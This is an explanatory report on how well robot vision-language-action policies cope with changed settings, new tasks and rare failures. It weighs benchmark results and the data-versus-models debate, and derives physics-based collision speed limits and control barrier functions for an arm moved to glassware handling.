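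The difference comes from how the team produced the demonstrations. They replayed the motions from the original demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the runs that succeeded. A new camera position changes the image but not the correct motion, so a replay is a valid demonstration for the new view. A new starting pose requires a different motion, and the extra data contained no examples of one. A moved target also requires a different motion, and the team left out such cases because they could not generate reliable motions for them automatically.

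The 92.8% depends on training with similar views. The cameras in the extra training data were only 5 degrees away from those in the test, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform from a much different angle. The result does support training on the range of positions where an owner might mount the camera. In simulation, adding another view of the same motion takes almost no extra work. On a real arm, a team could record each demonstration with several cameras at once.

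### New backgrounds, clutter and moved objects

A new background can cause much larger losses than the small ones many models showed. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark from X Square Robot, a company that also develops robot policies. The company recorded its training demonstrations in a simulated green-screen booth, then tested the policies both in the booth and in varied scenes. In three of the tasks, a mobile robot picks up an object, carries it elsewhere and puts it down. For these tasks, the company changed only the background and the appearance of the table. Its own model's success rate fell from 58.3% to 5.0% (6 successes in 120 attempts), and π0.5's fell from 29.2% to 0.8%, although both models had more time per attempt in the new scenes.

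The report doesn't identify the cause. The booth is a likely one, since training against a single plain background doesn't teach a model to ignore backgrounds. Unlike a fixed arm, a mobile robot also has to find its way to the table by sight. Like the booth, the fenced metal-sorting cell has a background that hardly ever changes.

Across all the benchmark's tabletop tasks, the company's model fell from 53.9% to 34.3% and π0.5 from 26.1% to 16.1%. Each policy attempted the same categories of task before and after the setting changed, so these falls measure the effect of a changed setting. But the changes varied by task. Every task got new backgrounds, lighting and tabletops, some also got new objects, layouts and instructions, and one group also got new grippers, camera positions and table heights.

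The average also hides large differences between tasks. The company's model still put fruit in a basket in 87.5% of attempts, down from 97.5%, while its success at putting a cup on a plate fell from 90% to zero. One task, picking objects off a turntable, improved from zero to 32.5%. That task counts as a whole category in the average, and without it overall success would have fallen from about 60% to 34%.

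These results call for some caution because X Square Robot ran the tests on its own benchmark and its own internal model ranked first. It also compared the simulator with real robots on eight tasks, using another of its models, and found a correlation of 0.74 between simulated and real success rates. In the worst mismatch, the real robot placed a pair of spectacles on a shelf in 70% of attempts and the simulated one never did. Simulated success rates for delicate work may therefore be far from the real ones, even where the simulator ranks tasks roughly correctly.

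*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found steeper falls. It tested 30 policies on 12 simulated tasks, first in a standard scene and then with random backgrounds, lighting and objects, plus up to 25 pieces of clutter. On a 100-point scale that gives credit for partial progress, π0.5 fell from 20.9 to 5.8. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which had the best score in the standard scene, fell from 22.0 to 1.6. An owner who chose between these two by their standard-scene scores would have picked the one that did worse in the random scenes. The highest score in the random scenes was 7.0, from Spatial Forcing, which adds training on three-dimensional structure to π0.5.

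*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) examined clutter separately, grouping simulated attempts to pick up an object by how many other objects were close to it. With five or more neighbours, every policy succeeded less than half as often as with none. In a sample of 200 scenes, the team traced almost the entire drop to robots that approached or grasped the wrong object. The modular planner TiPToP succeeded nearly twice as often as the best end-to-end policy, but its success rate also fell considerably as clutter increased.

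In the LIBERO-Plus experiments, extra objects did little harm to five of the ten models, which seems to conflict with the clutter test. The same models did much worse when Fei and colleagues moved the target. They conclude that the models had learned where the target usually was instead of what it looked like. That would explain both LIBERO-Plus results, because a robot that heads for a remembered position is not distracted by objects elsewhere. The policies in the clutter test had not been trained on the scenes and had to identify the target. A washing rack combines both difficulties, since it holds many similar glasses and people load it differently each time.

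### Hard tasks in a familiar setting

A policy can have a low success rate even when conditions stay the same. Chen and colleagues also ran 18 tasks on three kinds of real two-armed robot. They trained each policy on 100 human-operated demonstrations per task and kept the lighting, camera positions and object layouts consistent between sessions. The best of ten policies, π0.5, completed 12.8% of its 180 trials. Skilled operators who controlled the same arms remotely completed 100%, so the hardware was not the main obstacle.

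The team deliberately kept the setting the same in these trials, so the results reflect the difficulty of the tasks. π0.5 stacked bowls in six of ten trials, inserted tubes into holes in one of ten and hung up mugs in none. Ten trials per task give very wide confidence intervals, but the results are still relevant to glassware, because inserting tubes and hanging mugs resemble unloading a rack more than dropping metal parts into a bin does. The owner's robot may not have a high success rate at such work even before anything changes.

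In Guru and colleagues' tests of eight tasks, the highest success rate for any policy was 26.6%, for grasping an object by a suitable part. No policy succeeded when the target was inside a closed container such as a drawer. The policies had no training on these tasks, and the team has no earlier success rate for comparison, so the low rates mainly reflect how hard the tasks are without practice. The tasks are physically possible, because the team kept only scenes that a planner with full knowledge of the simulation could solve.

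The policies also tended to fail in the same scenes. Three of them all succeeded in 38 of 1,000 scenes, compared with about 5.5 expected if their successes were independent. Installing a second policy as a backup would therefore help less than it would if the two failed independently. Guru and colleagues suspect that shared training data is the cause. All the policies had been fine-tuned on DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations in which only about 17% of sampled scenes had four or more objects near the target.

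The same model can perform very differently on different benchmarks. OpenVLA-OFT has a 97.1% success rate on the original LIBERO tasks but averaged 0.02% on the simulated tasks of Chen and colleagues, even after training on demonstrations of most of them. The robots, tasks and training settings all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them.

### A new task for the same robot

The simplest way to give a VLA a new job is to write a new instruction. Rewording the old instruction lowered the ten models' scores by 25 points on average, one of the smaller drops in the table. The models might understand paraphrases, or the instruction might have little effect on what they do. To find out, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction on a group of tasks that involve picking out a named object, and did much worse only on long tasks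 with several steps.

The team then changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, and changed the success test to match. For example, "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the recordings the team examined, the robot carried out its original task, such as fetching the alphabet soup when told to fetch the butter.

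This result is the most directly relevant to repurposing. After a change of camera or background, the correct outcome stays the same, and the experiment measures how often the robot still achieves it. When the goal changes, repeating the trained behaviour is an error, and it can be hard to notice because the arm moves as smoothly as it did in its old job. For example, if every demonstration emptied the whole rack and the owner now asks for only the beakers, the arm may take the fragile flasks too. The old success rate doesn't reveal this problem, because a policy that ignores its instruction can score just as well in tests where the instruction never varies.

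The training data are probably responsible for much of the problem. In the object-picking group, each scene comes with one instruction, so a model can succeed while ignoring it. Another group of LIBERO tasks uses the same objects in every task, and only the instruction differs. Rewording mattered a great deal in this group, where OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 53.2% of tasks with reworded instructions, compared with 99.0% in the object-picking group. A team that fine-tunes a VLA for the glass rack should therefore record several instructions for the same scene.

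Newer policies also perform worse when the goal changes. Chen and colleagues included eight tasks that require familiar skills but have goals absent from the training data. The best policy, again π0.5, succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, compared with about 80% for human operators. π0.5 was already weak on the four groups of tasks it had trained for, where it succeeded in between 4.6% and 14.7% of attempts.

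Success also depends on the kind of instruction. In X Square Robot's tests with changed scenes, the company's model succeeded in 52.5% of attempts when the instruction joined conditions with "and", 57.5% with "or" and 2.5% when it contained a negation. Many safety instructions are negations, such as "do not touch the cracked glass".

The company also tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, by letting it choose gripper movements from camera images. On the negation task, Astra scored 48.5 points higher for progress than the company's own policy, so today's general models can interpret at least some of the instructions that robot policies get wrong. Its overall success rate was 36.2%, from only ten attempts in each scene. But Astra needed more than 30 seconds for each decision, and the simulator paused while it computed, whereas people in a laboratory would keep moving.

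A new task may also change what counts as success, even if the object stays the same. Guru and colleagues gave a robot instructions such as "pick up the hot pan" and counted an attempt as successful only if the robot held the pan by its handle. This roughly halved the success rate compared with lifting the object in any way, and explicitly telling the robot to use the handle made little difference. A glassware task might similarly require the robot to keep its gripper off a thin rim, and this experiment suggests that adding the requirement to the instruction would not be enough.

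### Several changes at once

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with every pair of six changes, which comes closer to the glassware job than any single change does. If two changes acted independently, each would leave the robot with a fixed fraction of its original success rate, and the expected rate for the pair would be

s₁ × s₂ / s₀

where s₀ is the rate with no change and s₁ and s₂ are the rates with each change alone. The model succeeded in 85.75% of attempts with a new background and 57.3% with a new camera position. With an original rate of about 97%, the formula predicts about 51% for the pair, but the measured rate was 37.7%. A new camera position combined with a new starting pose left 19%, where the formula predicts 23%. Of the 15 pairs, 12 differed from independence by more than chance would readily explain. A new background that costs 11 points by itself thus took away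 almost 20 once the camera had moved as well.

The better current models tolerate new lighting, new textures and reworded instructions if their training included enough variety and little else changes. They can learn to tolerate a moved external camera if trained on nearby views. They don't yet tolerate unfamiliar starting poses, targets in new positions, dense clutter or a new goal given only in the instruction. None of these results isolates a change of material, so they can't be used to estimate how much the switch from metal to glass alone would reduce performance.

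For the glassware job, the owner can keep some of the old conditions by mounting the camera in the same position relative to the arm, controlling the light and starting each run from the same pose. The glasses, their arrangement in the rack and the task itself still have to change, and the policy needs new demonstrations and new tests for those changes.

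## Can broader training data close the gap?

OpenVLA-OFT handled a moved camera once its training data included similar views. Several companies hope to get the same effect for every other kind of change by training on so many homes, objects, tasks and robots that little in a new job is unfamiliar.

Their results can support three different claims, which announcements often conflate. Higher average success means the robot completes more of its trials. Wider coverage means it works in more settings without new training for each. A bound on rare failures means harmful events, such as breaking a flask or hitting someone's hand, happen less often than a stated limit. If broader training raised an arm's success rate from 60% to 90% in every laboratory in a city, average success and coverage would both improve, but the owners still wouldn't know how often the remaining failures injure someone.

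### The debate at ICRA

In May 2025, the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) closed with an Oxford-style debate on whether data will solve robotics. There were six speakers, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*: Daniela Rus, Russ Tedrake and Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech, Frank Park of Seoul National University, and Aude Billard of EPFL. Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley moderated. Goldberg and every speaker except Kaelbling wrote the *Science Robotics* version, *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), with Nancy Amato and Seth Hutchinson. The evidence that Kaelbling took part, and for which side, therefore comes from her own laboratory's article, which doesn't mention Amato or Hutchinson.

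Rus and Tedrake argued for data. Rus said that physics provides clean models of controlled environments, but that outside them "those assumptions collapse". She granted that solutions from first principles are powerful where a task can be modelled, but said that such models can't capture some tasks at all, such as folding laundry or working safely next to a person on an assembly line. Her group uses sensors to record volunteers' muscle movements, gaze and fingertip pressure as they chop vegetables and pour liquids. Such data could supply some of what a camera misses, such as how firmly people grip something slippery.

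Tedrake argued that robustness emerges with scale. His team trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples, which differ in size, firmness and shape. As the set of demonstrations grew across several tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers previously had to program. Recovery is the most important part of the case for data, because it prevents much of the compounding of errors that makes imitation fail over long tasks.

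Billard replied that robotics differs from language and vision because real-world data is scarce, simulators are limited and tasks vary endlessly, so scaling up data without underlying structure risks producing brittle systems. Park said that data alone cannot fully capture what is known from physics and biology about motion, force and compliance (how far a joint or finger gives way under load). Kaelbling objected on safety grounds, saying that without models "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Garg favoured a hybrid, and described collaborative tasks where robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physics-informed model could anticipate.

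Rus and Tedrake also pointed out that engineers built working ships, engines and aeroplanes before anyone fully understood the principles. These examples show that experience can produce a machine that works, but they don't answer Kaelbling's question of how anyone would know when it will stop working. The two sides otherwise disagreed less than the motion suggests. Tedrake expected robots to need both data and models, and considered it unsettled which should take the lead.

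### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) quantifies the scarcity Billard describes, estimating that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motor commands. The largest such dataset reported at the time held about one year of material, which many operators and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, a robot dataset as large as a language model's would take 100,000 years to collect.

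The calculation assumes that data collection never speeds up, that robots need as much data as language models, and that an hour of robot motion teaches as much as an hour of reading. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but doubts it will happen soon.

He sees problems with using simulation or online video as a shortcut. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but is unreliable for handling objects, because contact forces, small deformations and friction are hard to model. He notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise finger and object movements from it.

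Goldberg proposes combining learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning separate modules based on geometry and physics that engineers can test and replace one at a time. The combination should make robots reliable enough to sell for a narrow job. The robots then collect data as they work, and this data improves them and prepares them for related jobs. He calls this cycle a data flywheel. His examples are Waymo's robot taxis and the parcel sorters of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years, and all of it would come from handling parcels.

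Figure's *Introducing Index* describes a faster source of data, a dataset of videos of people at work to which contributors were uploading 4.9 years of video every day. At that rate, the dataset would reach 100,000 years of video in about 56 years, or in seven months if Figure achieves the hundredfold expansion it plans. But the videos lack the motor commands that Goldberg considers necessary, and experiments are needed to find out whether they help a robot anyway.

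### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure published such an experiment on 17 September 2026. The company trained Helix 2.5, a model for its humanoid robot, on Index alone, then fine-tuned the model separately for three household chores with data collected elsewhere. It tested the robot in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that had supplied no training data. For comparison, it trained a second set of policies on the same chores, with the same design and settings but without Index. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces the counts from Figure's chart.

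| Chore | Required for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet smooth | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

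Figure's own text gives 9% instead of 8% for the policies without Index, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

The rules were stricter than in most robot demonstrations. Figure set aside the test toys, towels and bedding before the experiment, then used an AI model followed by human reviewers to check that none appeared in the data for the chores. It used one fixed version of the policy for each chore in all 30 homes. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, used blind evaluation and gave no credit for partly finished work. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial counted as a failure. However, Figure was measuring its own product, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have not had independent peer review.

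The difference between 8% and 56% is far too large to be chance, so pretraining on Index raised average success. The comparison policies started from random weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether Index is better than other kinds of pretraining. The earlier Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model, but Figure did not include that option in the controlled comparison.

Figure also points out that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.9% of Index, but 1.9% of a single day's uploads is about 34 days of video. Although the homes and objects were new to the robot, its training data could have included many examples of people folding towels or making beds.

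The overall rate of 56% is not directly comparable with the 97% grasp success of the metal-sorting system Pickalo, because Figure scored whole chores. If each of 14 toys has the same independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40% success rate for the chore implies about 94% for each toy. A robot that handled each item with 97% reliability would finish 14 in a row only 65% of the time. The comparison is rough, since Figure's robot had up to a minute for each toy and could retry. A robot that was 94% reliable with each glass would empty a rack of 20 without an error just over a quarter of the time.

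The evidence for wider coverage is also good. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, quotes the company as saying that the robot succeeded at least once in every home. If the 30 homes were a random sample, this would imply, with 95% confidence, that the robot would fail every attempt in at most about 10% of similar homes. One success per home is a low standard, though, because the robot made about 14 attempts in each. The average success rate of 56% could mean 56% in every home, or 80% in half of them and 32% in the rest, so a customer can't infer from it how often the robot would succeed in their own home.

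Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained and tested at the same site. Helix 2.5 matched that policy's success rate with half as much task data, in homes that were not in its training data. For the laboratory's owner, the equivalent would be a robot that had been trained on glass racks elsewhere and arrived ready to work. However, none of Figure's three chores involves anything that breaks, so a dropped item, such as a towel, can be picked up again.

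### New objects, appliances and robots

Physical Intelligence tested which training data helps its model π0.5 by removing one source at a time and measuring the share of subtasks completed, such as putting an object in the right place. In one test the robot had to move named objects of unfamiliar kinds into a drawer. The full model completed 94% of subtasks. This fell to 74% without captioned images and other material from the web, 49% without earlier data from other types of robot, and 31% without recordings of stationary robots in many other homes. In ordinary cleaning tasks, removing the web material made almost no difference (82% instead of 83%), so how much broader data helps depends on what is new about the task.

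Physical Intelligence also varied the number of places in the training data. It found that once the data covered about 100 places, π0.5 did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained on data from that home, so for those tasks broader data had almost eliminated the drop in performance in a new place. About one cleaning subtask in six still went wrong, and the company says that π0.5 often makes mistakes. The model also failed most of its RoboDojo trials with real arms, where the setting stayed the same.

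The company broadened the data further for the newer π0.7. Ai and colleagues trained it on good and bad demonstrations, failed attempts by earlier policies and videos of people. They labelled robot recordings by speed, by quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and by whether the robot made a mistake. Without these labels, adding lower-quality recordings of laundry folding could make the policy worse, but with them the policy kept improving. Variety also mattered, since removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

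One of the tests is close to the owner's problem because it used two UR5e arms, the model that Pickalo uses to sort metal parts. All the team's recordings of laundry folding came from other robots, mostly smaller and lighter ones, but π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e arms with an 80% success rate. It also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from straight above, whereas operators of a smaller robot had tilted the gripper. Ten expert operators, who also had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. They would presumably improve with practice, so the arms can do better than 80.6%.

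π0.7 also follows instructions better than the models that fetched the alphabet soup when told to fetch the butter. Ai and colleagues asked it to reverse a habit in its training data by putting rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish, and it did much better than its predecessors. In a second reversal, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, it needed help from a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. The world model generated a picture of how the scene should look after the next step, and the policy worked towards it.

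New appliances were harder for π0.7. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, because the job has several stages and can take five minutes. A person could talk the robot through it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained a planning model on these spoken instructions, and the robot did about as well alone as it had with coaching. The method needs no new recordings of arm movements, so it would appeal to an owner whose glass rack has an unusual latch.

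Across these experiments, success rates often exceed 90% on tasks from the training data and fall to between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't always tell which tasks are truly unseen, because related skills may be in the data under another label. This makes the 60% to 80% range hard to apply to other tasks. An owner would have to know whether glassware is as close to the training data as air fryers were, and even the developer may not know that because the dataset is so large.

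### Language models as robot controllers

Some researchers think robots may not need a specialised policy. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces the idea to Google's SayCan. In 2022, SayCan used a language model to divide a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, and left the movements to other software. A year later, Google trained an existing vision-language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could output gripper positions itself. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model (VLA). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a general-purpose model that can also specify gripper positions directly.

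An OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams calls the results after five attempts astonishingly good. Other users have posted videos of Astra picking up blocks and slicing cucumbers. Such videos show that the model can do a task, but not how often it fails. Astra also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, ahead of π0.5, but every policy in the benchmark's published comparison had a low score.

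Speed is the more immediate obstacle. Astra pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, and it paused even longer in X Square Robot's tests. Zeyu Shen of Princeton told Williams that the model reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Shen added that it is too large to run on a robot, so the robot would still need a small local model in case the connection failed. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movements.

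Astra is nonetheless some of the best evidence for the data side of the ICRA debate. If it learned mainly from text, images and computer use, then a robot can learn much of what it needs from data without motor commands, at least for slow tasks in scenes where nothing else moves, which excludes a glass rack with people working beside it.

### Rare failures

Independent evidence supports the claim about average success. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review from the research institute Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), cites a Toyota Research Institute comparison covering 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials. A pretrained model, fine-tuned for each task, matched or beat specialised models on nearly every task. The review is more cautious about coverage. It was published before Helix 2.5 and found that developers had rarely demonstrated transfer to new settings, with laundry and tidying as the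 main exceptions. It lists unexpected states of familiar objects as an open problem, such as a dishwasher that is nearly full instead of nearly empty; a glass rack varies in the same way.

None of these results comes close to bounding the rate of rare failures. Even if Helix 2.5 had succeeded in all 420 trials, Figure could have claimed, at 95% confidence, only that at most 0.7% of such trials fail. Figure also counts a trial as failed whether the robot leaves a toy on the floor or a person has to intervene in an emergency. A safety claim would need a separate count of the interventions.

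The problem remains even at higher success rates. In April 2026 Generalist AI, which trains its models on large collections of real robot data, claimed that its GEN-1 model succeeds 99% of the time on certain tasks. If a robot succeeds in 99 of 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 94.6% to almost 100%, and a result on selected tasks doesn't measure performance on others. With glassware, one failure in 100 could mean a broken glass every few racks.

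Goldberg's parcel sorters show what a large amount of data from one job can achieve. They have handled over 100 million packages in 22 years of combined running time, or about 520 an hour, and they drop a package "a few times an hour". If that means three to five, they drop between 0.6% and 1% of packages. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put the reliability of warehouse picking robots at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. The review's main example, Amazon's Vulcan arm, works in an area without people and calls for human help when it can't handle an item. These success rates come from robots in places designed around them, much like the fenced cell the sorting arm is about to leave.

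More data can make rare failures rarer. Suppose an arrangement of flasks occurs in one rack out of 10,000 and a policy needs 100 examples to learn it. Collecting those examples in ordinary operation would take about a million racks. At four minutes per rack, that is about 7.6 years of running time, which a fleet of 100 robots could complete in about a month. However, the recordings must contain whatever distinguishes the dangerous case, and they will not if the difference is wetness that the camera cannot detect.

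Average measures give little sign of whether this is happening. In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data and found that their error in predicting actions fell steadily. Extrapolating from the smaller models' errors gave the largest one's almost exactly. But the error is an average over recorded actions. If an arrangement makes up 0.01% of the recordings, a model could get every case of it wrong and its average error would barely change.

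A data flywheel also makes a bound harder to establish, because it retrains the policy on the fleet's recorded data, and the hours logged before each retraining provide little evidence about the new policy. To support a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, a manufacturer with 1,000 robots would have to leave the policy unchanged for about four months and have no dangerous failures in that time.

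## What does a physics-based guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

An owner can limit how hard an arm hits someone without first running it for millions of hours. The force of a collision depends on the arm's speed and mass and on how much the struck body part gives way. A controller that caps the speed therefore caps the force, whatever action the policy outputs and however large its errors in perceiving the scene. This cap works without a camera, but keeping the arm a set distance from people requires a different calculation, called a control barrier function, which uses the people's positions as input.

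### Limiting the force of a collision

ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Of the four modes of working together it describes, only power and force limiting permits contact while the robot is moving by itself. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit for this mode by modeling the robot as a mass m_R, the body part as a mass m_H, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k.

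Suppose the robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. The spring shortens until both masses move at the same speed, and the force peaks at that moment. Conservation of momentum gives the shared speed:

v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the contact. The difference is ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

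If no energy escapes as heat or sound, the spring has stored all of it. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k), so

F²/(2k) = ½μv²

and, with F as the largest permitted force, the highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) uses the same formula and lists the specification's values for 12 body regions. For hands and fingers, F is 140 N, k is 75 N/mm and m_H is 0.6 kg. The specification estimates m_R as half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the full mass of its load, including the gripper.

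The 140 N limit applies to a hand that the robot clamps against something. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, allows twice that, 280 N, for a brief impact on a hand that is free to move away. If an arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries a gripper and one glass that together weigh 1 kg, then m_R is 11 kg, μ is 0.57 kg, and the 280 N limit permits 1.36 m/s. At that speed the hand absorbs about half a joule, roughly the energy of a 100 g apple that has fallen half a metre.

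| Contact | Load | Largest force | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand, blunt surface | 1 kg | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Free hand, blunt surface | 5 kg | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Trapped hand, blunt surface | 1 kg | 140 N | 0.15 m/s |
| Trapped hand, blunt surface | 5 kg | 140 N | 0.13 m/s |
| Free hand, intact glass rim touching 0.2 cm² | 1 kg | 76 N | 0.37 m/s |
| Free hand, broken edge touching 0.01 cm² | 1 kg | 3.8 N | 0.018 m/s |

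A heavier load hardly matters for a free hand, because the hand is pushed aside and μ can never exceed the hand's mass of 0.6 kg. A hand trapped against a table can't move, so μ equals the robot's whole effective mass, and the extra 4 kg lowers the limit by 14%. The formula covers only the impact. If the motors keep pressing afterwards, the force depends on their torque limit, which the owner has to set separately.

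A sharp edge matters much more, because the specification also limits pressure. The largest permitted force is either the ordinary force limit or the pressure limit times the contact area, whichever is smaller. For the most sensitive part of the hand in DGUV's table, the pressure limit in a brief impact is 380 N/cm². An intact rim reduces the permitted speed to about a quarter, and a broken edge reduces it to 18 mm/s, which is too slow for useful work. Even that speed may not be safe, because DGUV (2019) describes the pressure limits as intended for semi-sharp surfaces, and modeling contact as a compressed spring doesn't account for a shard of glass slicing skin.

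The v in the formula is the speed at which the robot and hand approach each other. If someone reaches into the rack at 1 m/s, the arm may move toward the hand at only 0.36 m/s to stay within the 1.36 m/s limit. A robot without a camera can't measure the hand's speed, so its designer has to allow for a fast hand.

### Where the limits come from

The formula comes from physics, but it uses numbers about people that researchers obtained statistically. According to DGUV, the pressure limits come from an experiment in which 100 volunteers reported when pressure became painful. Each limit is the third quartile of the reported thresholds, so about three quarters of the volunteers already felt the onset of pain at that pressure. An arm that stays within the limits may therefore still cause slight pain. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries.

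ISO moved these rules into its main standard for robot installations in 2025. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2, incorporates most of the older specification and puts the contact limits in Annex M. Zanella and colleagues report that the methods for calculating contact are unchanged. The annex is "informative", meaning it gives guidance but sets no requirements of its own. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because designers can validate only a complete application, including its workpieces and task program, as collaborative. Advertising an arm as safe around people is therefore not evidence that it is safe around them when it holds glass.

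The speed cap can also fail. DGUV asks for safety functions that reach performance level d, meaning less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can support such a figure for a speed monitor by duplicating its channels and adding up the known failure rates of its components. A neural network's decisions can't be broken down into components with known failure rates, so supporting the same claim about a policy would take centuries of testing.

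### Measured collisions

*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) checked the contact model by making two robot arms hit a force gauge 934 times. The gauge sat firmly on a table and the arms moved straight down, as they might onto a hand resting there. For one arm, a UR10e with about 30 kg of moving parts, the formula permits 0.13 m/s if the arm clamps the hand and 0.26 m/s if it doesn't.

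The team fitted an equation to the measured forces. At 0.26 m/s and 14 cm above the level of the arm's base, the equation gives about 400 N at 0.61 m from the base and about 240 N at 0.89 m. The formula predicts 280 N at both places. An arm whose speed is set by the formula would therefore exceed the permitted force by more than 40% near its base and move more slowly than necessary farther out. The fitted equation was within about 6% of the measured forces in the test positions, so its error is too small to explain the difference.

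A likely cause is that the formula uses one effective mass for the whole arm. An arm's resistance to a push depends on its pose and the direction of the push, and a simple three-joint model reproduced the trend that Svarny and colleagues measured. How the arm reacts to contact also matters. The UR10e's controller made the arm bounce back, so it never clamped the gauge, whereas the other arm, a KUKA LBR iiwa, stayed in contact and oscillated. Manufacturers don't publish these controllers, so outsiders can't include them in the equations.

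*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) argues that the specification's speed limit is severely conservative, mainly because its formula usually overestimates the robot's effective mass. The measurements support this in parts of the workspace and contradict it in others. They cover only two arms and one direction of movement, but one unsafe region is enough to show that the formula is not a worst-case bound. Svarny and colleagues conclude that installers must measure a robot's impact forces on site, and DGUV also requires measurements where nobody has experience with the forces involved.

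### Keeping a distance

A control barrier function can prevent the collision altogether, under stronger assumptions. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the method for any quantity h that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the arm, let h be the distance to an obstacle minus the required clearance. The robot may choose any command that satisfies

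dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the arm is to the required clearance, the more slowly h may shrink. To see why h can't become negative, multiply it by e^(αt). The rate of change of this product is

e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh)

The condition makes the term in brackets zero or more, so the product never decreases. It therefore stays at or above its starting value h(0), which gives

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt)

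The right-hand side shrinks towards zero but never gets there. If h starts positive, it stays positive.

Suppose the arm is 0.50 m from a person's hand, the required clearance is 0.10 m and α is 1 per second. Then h is 0.40 m and dh/dt may be as low as −0.40 m/s, so the arm may approach at up to 0.40 m/s. At a distance of 0.30 m it may approach at up to 0.20 m/s, and at 0.15 m at up to 0.05 m/s. An arm that always used the full allowance would be 0.25 m away after one second and 0.12 m away after three. If h were never allowed to decrease, the arm could not approach at all. Ames and colleagues note that earlier methods imposed this requirement, which is stricter than necessary.

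The condition can work as a safety filter, a layer that checks the actions a policy proposes and changes any that would break a limit. At each moment, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the proposed one. At 0.50 m, it would leave a proposed approach speed of 0.20 m/s unchanged and reduce one of 0.60 m/s to 0.40 m/s. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so in principle the policy could be a VLA.

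### Dynamics, brakes, timing and state

The proof assumes that the arm moves as its equations predict. Suppose the arm approaches up to 0.05 m/s faster than the command specifies. The condition then guarantees only

dh/dt ≥ −αh − 0.05

and h can fall to −0.05/α. With α at 1 per second, the arm could come within 0.05 m of the hand instead of 0.10 m. An engineer who knows the size of the error can add 5 cm to the clearance. If nobody knows its size, there is no guaranteed distance. The method does tend to correct violations, because a negative h makes the condition demand movement away from the obstacle.

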